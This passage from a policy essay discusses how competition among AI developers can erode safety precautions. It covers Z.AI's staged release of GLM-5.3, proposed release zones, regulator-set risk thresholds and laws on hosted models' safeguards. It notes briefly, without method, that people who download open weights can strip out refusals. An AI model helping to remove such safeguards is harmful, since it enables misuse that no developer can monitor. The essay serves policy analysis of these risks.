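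Z.AI delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while security partners tested the model, added safeguards against malicious requests, and restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted partners. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also launched a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system.

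Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, reported knowing of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. Concordia AI works with Z.AI on risk management, so Wagner is not a neutral observer. Even so, the release shows that an open-weight developer under competitive pressure may add precautions instead of dropping them.

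Z.AI's precautions did not last the way a hosted model's can. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the company's temporary restrictions with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some users complained in *More refusals than 5.2* that the downloaded model refused more often than its predecessor. This suggests that some of the new safeguards remained in the weights, but people who download weights can remove refusals. In the formula, Z.AI delayed an addition to B by two weeks but did not make it smaller.

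### What could stop the drift

Staged release works on the first step, and Tse and colleagues would make it more systematic by sorting models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a "green" model with ordinary precautions. For a "yellow" model, it should consider a gradual release, access for vetted researchers or a hosted service while it evaluates the risk of publishing the weights. It should suspend the release of a "red" model. If a published model later turns out to be red, only measures elsewhere in society can help. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to review periodically whether accumulated growth in capabilities has changed the right threshold for release, which addresses slow drift directly. But the framework is voluntary, and a developer that wants to publish can place its own model in a lower zone.

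Shared thresholds address the second step. Koessler and colleagues note that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set out the points at which severe risks would become intolerable. But each company could choose its own points and baseline. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set those limits. In American aviation, for example, the regulator rather than the airlines sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

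A regulator could limit the total across all releases instead of limiting each one. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar change in the rules for American rocket launches, which used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards. The government replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI regulator would have to divide the total allowance among developers. If the total were 5 percentage points and the regulator expected ten releases, each would get half a point, far too little to measure in a trial. If the allowance went to whoever released first, later companies would get nothing.

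A fixed baseline avoids most of this difficulty. It limits how much help any one model may give, and ten interchangeable models do not give ten times as much help as one. The regulator would still have to allow for people combining models and for how poor current risk estimates are. Koessler and colleagues think that estimated risk should inform decisions but not settle them until the estimates are more reliable, partly because a strict limit encourages companies to produce low estimates.

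Binding law can act on the third step by requiring developers of hosted models to keep certain safeguards whatever their rivals release. GovAI notes that legislators have already drawn on companies' voluntary frameworks for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. But SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and does not set a minimum level of protection. Developers could also agree among themselves to keep certain safeguards, without legislation. Anthropic has made a one-sided version of such an agreement by promising to try to match a competitor's better protections. GovAI hopes other companies will copy this promise because it rewards improvement.

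These measures differ in how far they reach an open-weight developer in another country.

| Measure | Step it can stop | Does it constrain an open-weight developer abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Release | Only if the developer chooses it or its own government requires it |
| Fixed baseline in a company's policy | Counting | No, but it works without that developer's cooperation |
| Law on hosted models' safeguards | Relaxing | No, but it stops other companies from following |
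| Law on releasing weights | Release | Only where the government has power over the developer |
| Agreement among developers | Any of the three | Only if the developer joins and keeps to it |

A government can fine a foreign developer that does business in its territory or bar it from selling there. These penalties do little against a developer with no local staff or customers, and they cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. The developer's own government has much more influence. Tse and colleagues report that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has recommended that open-source developers and communities work together to define prohibited uses and security obligations more clearly. The recommendation is not binding. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence, which would leave careless developers fewer places from which to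 release a model.

Companies can refuse to count a foreign release as making information freely available, or refuse to relax their own rules because of it. But users who still face refusals may then move to less-guarded models, where no developer can monitor misuse. Competition can therefore make a company's standard harder to keep, even though another developer's release cannot lower it by itself.
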